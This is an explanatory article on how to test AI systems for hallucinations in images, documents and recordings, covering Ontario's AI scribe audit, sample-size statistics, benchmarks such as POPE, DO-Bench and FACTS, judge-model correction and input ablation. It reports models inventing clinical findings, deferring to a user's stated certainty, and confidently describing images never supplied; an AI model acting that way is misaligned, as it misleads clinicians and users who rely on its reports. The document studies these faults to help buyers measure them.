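| For text | For images, documents and sound |
|---|---|
| Write down the task and what counts as an error | State what the source is, what a person can make out in it, and when abstention is correct |
| Hold back cases from real use | Use the files as the system will receive them, such as phone photographs and uncut recordings |
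| Set a pass mark for each critical criterion | Set separate marks for inventions, substitutions, omissions and failures to abstain |
| Run each case several times | Also photograph the page again, or trim a second of silence from the recording |
| Report confidence intervals | Count speakers or documents, not clips or fields |
| Run the test again when the model or prompt changes | Do the same for a new camera, scanner, microphone, file format or form layout |

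A written definition prevents arguments later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the system should handle unusual cases. Writing the test cases forces them to decide. For an AI scribe, one unusual case is a patient who names a drug and corrects herself a minute later.

Whoever adjusts the prompt must not use the final test cases to do it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on test cases one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, though it adds that the number of cases matters more than the percentages. A buyer with 300 recordings who followed this split would have only 60 to 90 for the final test. Most buyers do little tuning, so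 they can keep nearly all their files for the final test.

All the files from one speaker or supplier should go on the same side of the split. If a prompt is tuned on a supplier's invoices and then tested on more invoices in the same layout, it will look better than it is. The final test cases should also stay private, because a developer could train a model on published ones. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

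Repeated runs matter because the same model can give different output for the same file, even on its most predictable setting, but they can't replace more cases. In a test of 99 programming problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model. It recommends two or three runs in a pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems if further runs would add little. The exact percentages may not hold for recordings, but the same reasoning applies, because running one consultation fifty times gives no information about how the model will perform on the next patient's.

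### Faulty files and the people most exposed to errors

A test set of clean files misses many of the failures described so far. The set also needs inputs for which the right response is a partial answer or no answer.

| Input | Example | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | An invoice total with two illegible digits | The legible characters, with the others marked as unreadable |
| Cropped | A photograph that cuts off the bottom of the invoice | The visible fields, and a statement that the total is missing |
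| Silent | A recorder left running in an empty room | No transcript and no note |
| Missing | A failed upload, so that only the prompt arrives | A statement that there is no file |
| Wrong | A delivery note in place of the invoice | A statement that the file is not an invoice |

A tester can make one of these files in a minute or two, for example by muting a recording or cropping a photograph, and already knows the correct output. Leaving out the file is a pass-or-fail check here, whereas input ablation compares scores across the whole test.

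The set also needs files that are difficult but usable, such as a faint photocopy that a person can still read. Otherwise a system could pass by refusing anything imperfect.

Some speakers are more exposed to errors than others. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, and the Auditor General of Ontario warns that an AI scribe may misinterpret health details when a doctor or patient has an accent it handles badly. Testers should deliberately include such speakers, because a random sample may contain only two or three of them.

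A small test set can reveal a severe problem in one of these groups but not a modest one. The gap in the Whisper study was half a percentage point, and a new test would need about 9,000 independent segments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

### How Ontario tested AI scribes

Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors from which clinicians could buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario examined the process in her May 2026 report. Bidders first declared that they met the basic requirements, and the agency then scored them as follows.

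| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security, including audits and risk assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, including training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 |
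| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A local presence was worth about eight times as many points as accurate notes. Vendors needed 371 points in total, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias could still have reached 407 points and been approved.

The accuracy score was based on two simulated recordings of consultations, which were the same for every vendor. Vendors ran the recordings through their own systems offline and submitted the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General warned that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes, though she did not report that any had. Vendors had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to supply test results.

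Medical professionals from two health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then assessed the notes. The audit's failure counts come from these evaluators' comments, which the auditors reviewed. Nine of the 20 scribes invented content. Some notes recorded "no masses found", for example, although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Twelve scribes recorded incorrect information, naming a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed mental-health details in at least one of the two tests, and six of them did so in both.

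Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that these errors arose while the province was reviewing the scribes, not in operational use. He added that clinicians always review the notes before making a decision, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. Auditor General Shelley Spence answered that the scribes were in use and that her own doctor had used one during a recent visit. According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, officials also said they had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians using the tools.

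Crawford is right that the counts are not error rates from real consultations. But the purpose of such a test is to find errors before purchase, and the province approved these vendors after its own evaluators had seen the errors. The lack of harm reports is weak evidence of safety, because a wrong drug in a note can go unnoticed for months and people may never trace it back to the software.

Approval also influenced doctors. The physicians Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the province had assured doctors that approved scribes met its requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage. They consider the reliance on vendors' own claims a more important finding than the hallucinations.

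Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, though it cited only security and privacy as the reason, and said it would consider live demonstrations. A national scribe programme has since included vendor testing and live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

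### How many cases are enough

Even with a sensible scoring system, two recordings could not have shown that a scribe was accurate. If a system makes a critical error in a fraction p of consultations, the chance of seeing none in n independent consultations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With two recordings, p is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. A scribe that makes a critical error in three out of four consultations would still make none in either recording about 6% of the time.

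The rule of three is a shortcut that works well for tests of about 30 cases or more. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation becomes np = 3, or p = 3/n.

| Independent cases, all without error | True error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

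The rule also gives the number of test cases needed. To rule out an error rate above 1%, a buyer needs 3/0.01, or 300, cases with no errors. One error in 300 cases raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

Two recordings can't separate good vendors from bad ones either. Suppose all 20 Ontario scribes were equally poor and invented something in 26% of consultations. Each scribe would then have a 45% chance (1 − 0.74²) of inventing something in at least one of two independent tests, so about nine of the 20 would fail, which is the number the evaluators recorded. The other eleven may therefore have passed by luck rather than because they are better products.

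Comparing two similar products takes more cases than rejecting a bad one. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimated how far apart two models must be before a small sample from a text benchmark, MMLU-Pro, can rank them consistently. The difference had to be about 6.6 percentage points with 50 randomly chosen questions and 4.4 points with 100. If two scribes score 91% and 93% on 100 recordings, the buyer should choose between them on other grounds.

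### Why several clips from one speaker count for less

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Ten clips of the same patient share a voice, an accent, a microphone and probably a room, so a scribe that handles the first clip correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. The same is true of ten invoices from one supplier, or of the eight fields on one invoice when glare covers half the page.

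A text test has the same problem when several questions refer to one passage. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a clustered standard error, which treats related questions as a group when estimating the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites work in which the clustered standard error was more than three times the ordinary one. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so if it is three times as large, 300 cases carry as much information as about 33 independent ones.

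A rough formula gives the effective number of cases:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of clips, m is the number from each speaker, and ρ measures how alike the results for one speaker are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For example, a test set might have 300 clips, ten from each of 30 speakers. If ρ is 0.3, the set provides as much information as 300/3.7, or about 81, independent clips. Finding no errors would then be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.7%, compared with 1% for 300 independent clips. If ρ is 1, the set is equivalent to only 30 independent clips and the upper bound is 10%.

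Testers rarely know ρ before they start, so the safest plan is to record 300 different speakers once each. If that is impossible, they should count speakers instead of clips, and count a speaker as a failure if any of their clips fails. The bound then describes the share of speakers affected, which is often what a clinic wants to know.

### What labelling costs

The main objection to all this is the time labelling takes. To check a scribe, somebody has to listen to the consultation and write down what the note should contain, which takes far longer than reading a page of text. But a small stratified set, with a fixed number of cases from each important group, is feasible.

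The example below assumes recordings of about ten minutes. One clinician takes 30 minutes to listen and list the facts the note must include, and a second takes ten minutes to check the list. Comparing one product's note with the list takes six minutes. These times are guesses, and a pilot with ten recordings would show whether they are realistic.

| Contents and cost | Small set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
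| Ordinary consultations | 20 | 140 |
| Speakers with accents that are rare in training data | 10 | 40 |
| Speakers with a speech or language disorder | 10 | 40 |
| Background noise or several people talking | 10 | 40 |
| Long silences, as during an examination | 10 | 40 |
| Total usable recordings | 60 | 300 |
| Silent, cut-off, missing or wrong files | 20 | 60 |
| Hours to prepare the set | 42 | 205 |
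| Hours to check one product, one run | 6 | 30 |
| Upper bound if no usable recording has an error | 5% | 1% |

The test set needs preparing only once, because the same recordings and lists can be used for every product and every later version. Screening all 20 of Ontario's approved vendors once with the small set would take about 162 hours. Crawford said that doctors using scribes save five to seven hours a week on average. At five hours each, 33 doctors would together save about as much time in one week as the screening takes.

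A clinic with three doctors can't spend 205 hours on a test, but it could use the small set or share a full one with other clinics. Simulated consultations take less time to label because the script already contains most of the answers, and they don't use patients' private conversations. Actors speak more clearly than most patients, though, so at least some recordings should be real.

Judge models can reduce the time spent checking notes. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), based on a pilot in which companies tested real applications, concludes that judge models are necessary but need to be designed carefully and calibrated against human assessments. It adds that cheaper, simpler methods sometimes work. For example, a short program can compare the drug names in a note with those on the list.

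A stratified set usually has a higher raw error rate than everyday work because it contains a larger share of difficult cases. To estimate the everyday rate, the tester multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of real consultations and adds the results. Suppose a scribe makes errors in 2 of 140 ordinary recordings (1.4%) and 6 of 40 with long silences (15%), and that long silences occur in 5% of real consultations. Ignoring other groups, the everyday rate is 0.95 × 1.4% + 0.05 × 15%, or about 2.1%, while the raw rate is 8 out of 180, or 4.4%.

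### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version tested. As the C.D. Howe Institute notes, the Ontario findings concern tools in use up to summer 2025, and their accuracy can improve or worsen as vendors update them. A contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes before they take effect and to give the buyer time to rerun the test.

Companies that host the same model can run it with different settings or in a compressed form that performs worse, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network advises testers to record the model version, provider, prompt and settings with every result. The software that prepares recordings and scans can also affect results. For example, some programs that run Whisper lack its check for silence.

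The old and new versions should process the same files so the tester can compare them case by case. Even if each makes six errors in 300 recordings, the new version may still have fixed five old errors and introduced five new ones, including a wrong dose. Having a test ready also makes upgrades quicker. Anthropic says that teams with one can adopt a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing.

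A test set becomes less useful over time. Once someone has studied the failures and changed the prompt to fix them, those cases have become tuning data, and a later pass on them proves little. Replacing some recordings each year and adding user-reported errors to the tuning set keeps the final test useful. A vendor that fails should be tested on new recordings next time, since repeated attempts at the same ones give it more chances to pass by luck.

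### Setting a limit for each kind of error

Pass marks depend on what an error would do and who would catch it. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, from a company that tests AI systems, advises organisations to set thresholds according to their own tolerance of risk. One way to turn that tolerance into a number is:

highest acceptable rate = errors tolerated per week / (cases per week × share of errors that reviewers miss)

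Suppose a clinic has 500 consultations a week and will tolerate one wrong drug in its records every four weeks, or 0.25 a week. If the doctors catch half of the errors when they review the notes, the scribe's highest acceptable error rate before review is 0.25 / (500 × 0.5), or 0.1%. By the rule of three, to show that the scribe meets this limit, the clinic would need to test it on 3,000 recordings and find no wrong drugs.

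Few buyers can run a test that large. A 300-recording test can still exclude products with an error rate above 1%, but the clinic then needs another safeguard for medicines, such as software that compares every drug in the note with the prescription.

Strict limits also reject some good products. A scribe with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of processing 300 recordings without an error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A buyer who finds that too strict can use a larger set and allow a few errors, but should decide this before seeing any results.

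The table below applies these ideas to an AI scribe tested on the full set, with one recording per patient. The scribe processes each recording three times, and the recording counts as a failure if any of the three notes contains the error. The last column shows the largest number of failures that keeps the 95% upper bound within the limit. The limits are examples for a clinic whose doctors review every note, and they apply to the mix of recordings in the set.

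Current products may well fail, judging by the hallucination rate in the Tortus study. A buyer whose preferred scribe fails can narrow its task, for example by taking the list of medicines from the prescribing system instead, and then retest it on new recordings.

| Kind of error | Highest acceptable rate | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented treatment, test, diagnosis or finding | 1% | 0 of 300 |
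| Wrong drug or dose | 1% | 0 of 300 |
| Omission of a critical fact, such as an allergy or suicidal thoughts | 2% | 1 of 300 |
| Other invented or wrong content | 5% | 8 of 300 |
| Other invented or wrong content within any one exposed group | 15% | 2 of 40 |
| Omission of any other fact on the list | 10% | 21 of 300 |
| Note written from a silent, missing or wrong file | 5% | 0 of 60 |
| Abstention on a usable recording | 3% | 3 of 300 |

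## Scoring the outputs

A limit such as one missed allergy in 300 notes works only if everyone who scores the notes counts errors the same way. Character and word error rates compare a transcript with the one correct text, but a caption or summary has no single correct wording. Scorers therefore break the output into single statements, called claims, and check each one against the source.

### Splitting an output into claims

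Suppose a photograph shows a white kettle on a kitchen table and no toaster. A model writes, "A red kettle stands on the table beside a toaster, ready for the family's breakfast."

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is a kettle | Supported | It is visible |
| The kettle is red | Contradicted | It is white |
| The kettle is on the table | Supported | It is visible there |
| There is a toaster | Contradicted | The photograph shows the whole kitchen and no toaster |
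| The kettle is for a family's breakfast | Uncheckable | Nothing shows who will use it or when |

A claim is uncheckable if the source neither confirms it nor rules it out. It is still a hallucination if the model presents it as something the source shows. Uncheckable claims need a separate count because scorers disagree about them more and a wider source might settle them. For example, a recorded consultation may not reveal whether a patient has had asthma since childhood, but her medical file probably does. Scorers don't count general knowledge that the model offers as such, like how long a kettle takes to boil, because it is not a claim about the source.

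The error count depends on how scorers split sentences. "A shiny four-slice toaster with its lead unplugged" could count as one error or four, although the model invented only one object. A simple rule is to count an invented object once and ignore its properties. Whatever the rule, scorers should apply it to every product.

### Inventions and omissions side by side

Suppose the kitchen photograph contains ten objects that a caption should mention. A model names eight objects, but two of them are not in the photograph, so it has named six of the ten and missed four.

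invention rate = unsupported claims / all claims = 2/8 = 25%

omission rate = required items missed / all required items = 4/10 = 40%

The table compares this caption with a short one ("A kettle on a table") and a very long one. F1 combines the two rates into a single score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is 1 minus the invention rate and R is 1 minus the omission rate.

| Caption | Objects named | Absent objects named | Present objects missed | Invention rate | Omission rate | F1 |
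|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 80% | 33% |
| Ordinary | 8 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| Very long | 15 | 5 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 80% |

Counting only invented objects gives the terse caption a perfect score, though it says almost nothing. F1 ranks the very long caption first, despite its five invented objects, but an insurer listing the contents of a burnt kitchen couldn't accept that caption. The results should therefore include both rates.

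### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, an early measure of invented objects in captions, in 2018. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

The ordinary caption above has a CHAIRᵢ of 25% and counts as one failed caption in CHAIRₛ. The terse caption scores a perfect zero on both, because neither formula penalizes omissions.

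CHAIRₛ also depends on caption length. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the image, a caption that names three objects has a 14% chance of including at least one absent object, while one that names 20 has a 64% chance. A developer could improve the score just by shortening the captions.

CHAIR needs no judge model, so it takes little compute and its results are repeatable. A program matches the words of the caption against a list of object names and their synonyms. The names come from COCO, a large collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. These include toasters but not kettles, so CHAIR would catch an invented toaster but miss an invented kettle. It does not check colours, numbers or positions.

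### POPE

POPE, the 2023 benchmark that several of the experiments on causes used, avoids the problem of length by asking questions such as "Is there a toaster in the image?" It takes 500 photographs from COCO and asks six questions about each, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, explain. Three questions concern objects that the labels list as present, and three concern objects that they don't list. POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

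- Random: any of the 80 kinds of object that the photograph lacks.
- Popular: the objects that are most common in the collection as a whole.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph.

On POPE, the open model InternVL2.5-26B wrongly reported as present 4% of the absent objects chosen at random and 24% of those chosen adversarially, so a POPE score means little unless the developer says which version it comes from.

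POPE covers only whole objects. Its questions name the object, so it can't show what the model would have mentioned unprompted. A different metric, the mirage score, measures whether a right answer depended on the image at all.

The main POPE score is F1, with "yes" as the positive class, which can hide a model's tendency to answer yes. A model that answers yes to every question gets an F1 of 67%. Of the 17 open models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 over the three versions, 90.1%, although it reported 14% of the absent objects as present. PaliGemma2-3B reported fewer than 3% of the absent objects as present but ranked fourteenth, because it also answered no for many objects that were labeled as present.

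### Errors in POPE's labels

Many of those denials were correct. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous. Of the objects labelled present, 9.3% were absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Labels for absent objects were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous.

The original labels listed a kite as an umbrella and parsley as broccoli. They also left out people behind glass and a sliver of carrot in a coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

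Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored the same 17 models. The table gives ranks by average F1. The last column shows the percentage of objects absent according to the corrected labels that each model reported as present.

| Model | Rank, original labels | Rank, corrected labels | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 13.9 |
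| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 5.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 | 16 | 13.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 3.9 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 2.9 |

The correction mostly helped cautious models. InternVL2.5-78B had apparently missed 254 of 1,500 objects, but at least 175 of these misses came from wrong or ambiguous labels. The changes in rank make the correction's effect look larger than it was, though, because the original F1 scores of all 17 models lay within five points of each other.

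Faulty labels had also hidden real errors. In the random version, correcting the labels roughly doubled most models' false reports. Ovis2-4B's count, for example, rose from 24 to 49. The model had said yes to objects that weren't there, and the old labels had wrongly listed those objects as present. A tester who rechecks labels only where they differ from the system's answers would miss these errors, so the check should also include a random sample of cases where the two match.

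As models improve, label errors make up more of the mistakes that remain. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method for speeding up models that inspect images in several steps. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of the answers the system gave after a single view counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right and 41 concerned ambiguous objects, leaving 56 clear errors. The share of label errors is probably so high because the system answers after a single view only when the case looks easy.

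POPE is still easy for many models even with corrected labels. Neuhaus and Hein note that many already classify more than 90% of present objects and more than 90% of absent objects correctly, and they recommend adding a benchmark with absent objects that are harder to rule out.

### What DO-Bench separates

A model can deny that an object is present because it failed to see it, or because the prompt suggested that the object wasn't there. POPE's score does not distinguish the two. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to separate them with 124 artificial scenes. Each scene contains one object that is unusual for the setting and lacks one that is typical of it, which the researchers had edited out of the picture. Models answer ten yes-or-no questions about each scene:

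- Four questions ask about the unusual object. The picture stays the same, but the prompt changes from neutral to "I suspect", "I believe" and finally "I am certain" that the object is not there.
- Two more ask about the same object in neutral words, after cropping the picture to the object and its surroundings, and then to the object alone.
- Four ask about the missing object, again with four strengths of wording.

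The perception score is 100 minus the average percentage of false denials on the two cropped pictures. The robustness score is 100 minus the average of two areas, one for the unusual object and one for the missing object. Each is the area under the curve of errors against strength of wording. If a model denies the unusual object in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of scenes as the wording gets stronger, the area is (10/2 + 20 + 30 + 40/2) / 3, or 25. If the area for the missing object is 15, the average is 20 and the robustness score is 80.

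| Model | Accuracy (%) | Perception | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 47.6 | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

With 124 scenes, the perception scores have a margin of error of roughly four to six points, so InternVL2.5-2B, a very small model, recognised the cropped objects about as well as GPT-5.2. The two models differed greatly in robustness, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

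The perception and robustness scores don't fully separate the two abilities. The right answer to every perception question is yes, so a model that always says yes scores 100. The robustness score includes errors made under neutral wording, so a model can lose points for misperceiving the image even if the wording has no effect on it. Anyone running a similar test could instead report how much the error rate rises from the neutral to the strongest wording.

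The stronger prompts also test whether a model defers to the user, which is a narrower fault than relying on the language prior. A model that agrees when told "I am certain there is no kettle" has a different fault from one that predicts a chair beside every table. Wang and colleagues found similar trends in a small check with 50 real photographs.

### FACTS and the gap between images and text

Yes-or-no questions say little about the paragraphs that people usually ask for. FACTS, a set of four benchmarks that Google released in December 2025, scores free-form answers. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a multimodal part with 1,522 questions about images. For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A judge model then gives two verdicts on each answer:

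- Coverage: the answer includes the essential facts.
- No contradiction: nothing in the answer conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge.

An answer counts as accurate only if it gives the essential facts and contains no errors. In one example, a model described a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the H and the I in yellow. It gave all four essential facts, but the answer was inaccurate because it placed the artist's signature in white inside the mural, when the signature is in black underneath.

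The published percentages make it possible to work out how often each fault occurred, alone or with the other.

| Answers (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.1 | 44.1 | 39.2 |
| Complete, but with a contradiction | 22.3 | 15.8 | 22.9 |
| Incomplete, without a contradiction | 11.2 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Incomplete and with a contradiction | 20.4 | 19.5 | 26.0 |

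Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are too close in accuracy to rank, since each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. But 43% of Gemini's answers contained a contradiction, compared with 35% of GPT-5's. A buyer would choose GPT-5 if mainly worried about invented details, or Gemini if mainly worried about omissions.

The method has two weaknesses. A detail that nothing confirms or contradicts can pass, so the test undercounts uncheckable claims. A model that admits it cannot tell fails for lack of coverage, just as it would for a wrong guess. The recall part of FACTS handles the second problem better because it also reports how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more of those questions correctly than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 declined more often and was right more often when it did answer (64.3% against 58.2%).

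Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score across the four parts was 46.1%, on images. It scored 69.0% on answers based on a document, 76.4% on recalling facts without help and 83.8% on questions that call for a web search. The four parts are too different for these scores to show that the model is much less reliable with images than with text.

Cheng and colleagues chose each type of question differently. They kept a recall question only if five open models all got it wrong, and dropped search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. For the document part, they told the question writers to avoid questions that needed expert knowledge or mathematics. They describe no comparable filter for the image questions. Changing any of these rules would have changed the gap.

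The image questions also require knowledge that isn't in the picture. One asks for the genus of a brown butterfly, and another asks for the year a Mexican locomotive entered service. A model could describe every visible detail of the butterfly correctly and still get its genus wrong. That error of knowledge would matter little to a buyer who wants invoices transcribed.

Answer length and scoring strictness also differ. A search question usually has one short answer, while an image description may contain twenty claims, any of which can make it fail. In the document part, a single unsupported claim fails an answer, even if nothing contradicts it. That rule is stricter than the one for images, so it would tend to narrow the gap.

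Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), says that the multimodal part generally had the lowest scores. That part had the lowest average, about 37% across the 15 models, but eight of the models scored lower on another part. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 39.2% on the multimodal part and 30.6% on recall. A fair comparison of media would test the same model on the same facts twice, once as a photographed page and once as typed text.

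These figures date from December 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since then. Kaggle, Google's data science site, runs a live leaderboard that accepts new models, and it withholds some of the questions.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish the results of their own tests of each new model in a document called a model card or system card. Mashable found in May 2026 that Google had not reported hallucination rates for its latest models. A Google spokesperson said the company would publish more safety results with the rest of its Gemini 3.5 series. Mashable's article also mistakenly treated FACTS scores, which it gave as 68.8% to 83.8%, as the accuracy of Google's search answers. The benchmark selects for difficult questions, while ordinary searches include many easy ones.

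A buyer should find the card for the exact model, because one company may publish several. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026, separately from Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated in September. A result for one does not apply to the other. Buyers should be equally careful with OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, where a general hallucination rate may come entirely from text questions.

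A separate figure for images or audio can be compared with one for text only if the developer used similar tasks and the same definition of an error for both. It also needs a baseline rate, which OpenAI's figure for gpt-4o-mini-transcribe lacks. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, and the safest solution is for buyers to run each product on their own test set.

### Checking a judge model against people

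A judge model can check thousands of claims in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but it also makes mistakes. These are measured by its sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity, the share of correct claims it does not flag.

To measure both, the tester takes a random sample of claims from the product under test. Two people check each claim against the image or recording without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settles any disagreement.

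The judge's count then needs correcting, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 8% of claims, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the true error rate is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.05/0.77, or about 6.5%. Of 10,000 claims, about 650 would be real errors. The judge would flag 520 of them and miss 130, and would also flag 280 correct claims. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

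When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity, because nearly all the claims are correct and even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The flagged rate is 8% throughout the table.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 97% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 97% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 95% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 99% | 8.9% |

Changing the specificity by two points shifts the estimate by more than two points, while changing the sensitivity by ten points shifts it by about one. Measuring a specificity of 97% to within one point takes about 1,100 correct claims.

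A small random sample also contains few errors. At a true rate of 6.5%, 300 claims include about 20, and a judge that catches 16 of them could have a sensitivity anywhere from about 58% to 92%. It is more efficient to sample the flagged and unflagged claims separately, for example 200 of the first kind and 400 of the second, and estimate the true rate directly:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flagged claims that are wrong + unflagged rate × share of unflagged claims that are wrong

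In the example, 65% of the flagged claims and 1.4% of the unflagged ones are wrong, so the true error rate is 0.08 × 0.65 + 0.92 × 0.014, again about 6.5%.

Overall agreement with people is a poor way to choose a judge. Cheng and colleagues tested judges for the document part of FACTS on 320 answers. Their published figures imply that people found unsupported content in 68 of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly flagged 42 of the 252 good answers, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly flagged 69. The two judges agreed with people on 76% and 72% of the answers, respectively. A judge that approved everything would have agreed on 79% but caught none of the 68. The researchers chose these two judges by a score that gives equal weight to good and bad answers, and used both because a model tends to favour its own output.

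The correction also fails if the judge behaves differently on the outputs being scored. In validation, the FACTS judge's coverage verdicts on image questions were correct for 64.2% of complete answers and 82.6% of incomplete ones. The judge passed 68.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. From these figures, the formula gives a corrected coverage of 109%, which is impossible. Some of this may be chance, but the judge's error rates probably differed between the validation answers and Gemini's. A tester comparing two products should therefore check the judge on a sample of outputs from each.

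A corrected rate is only an estimate for the whole set and does not identify the errors the judge missed. A judge with 80% sensitivity would miss one wrong drug in five, so if the limit is no wrong drug in 300 recordings, a person has to check every drug and dose in the notes. Drugs and doses are a small part of the claims in most notes, and the judge can check the rest.

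## Testing whether the answer depends on the input

A test can have accurate labels and a reliable judge and still not show whether the model used the input. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a sound benchmark: one question asks what makes a "moo" sound, and a model can answer "a cow" without hearing the clip.

Input ablation tests whether answers depend on the source by comparing scores with and without it. If accuracy barely changes, a high score is weak evidence that the model can read the source. The questions may reveal the answers, or the model may see too poorly for the image to help much. *MicroVQA* (2025), which presents a benchmark of microscopy questions, warns against ignoring the possibility of poor vision. Biologists who reviewed 30 wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed half of them to misperceived images.

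Benchmark designers have tried to remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 manually reviewed questions that need the image. Some of the source questions came from ScienceQA, and *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reported that a text-only model could answer over half the questions in that collection. The MicroVQA team found that GPT-4o scored 93% without images on an early version of their test, so they used software to rewrite the questions and wrong options. On the final version, OpenAI's o1 still scored 49.2% without images and 52.8% with them, while random guessing would score 22%.

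### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford study, introduced the term "mirage" and is unrelated to the two MIRAGE benchmarks described earlier. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them as text with no image attached to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. On average, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time.

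The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

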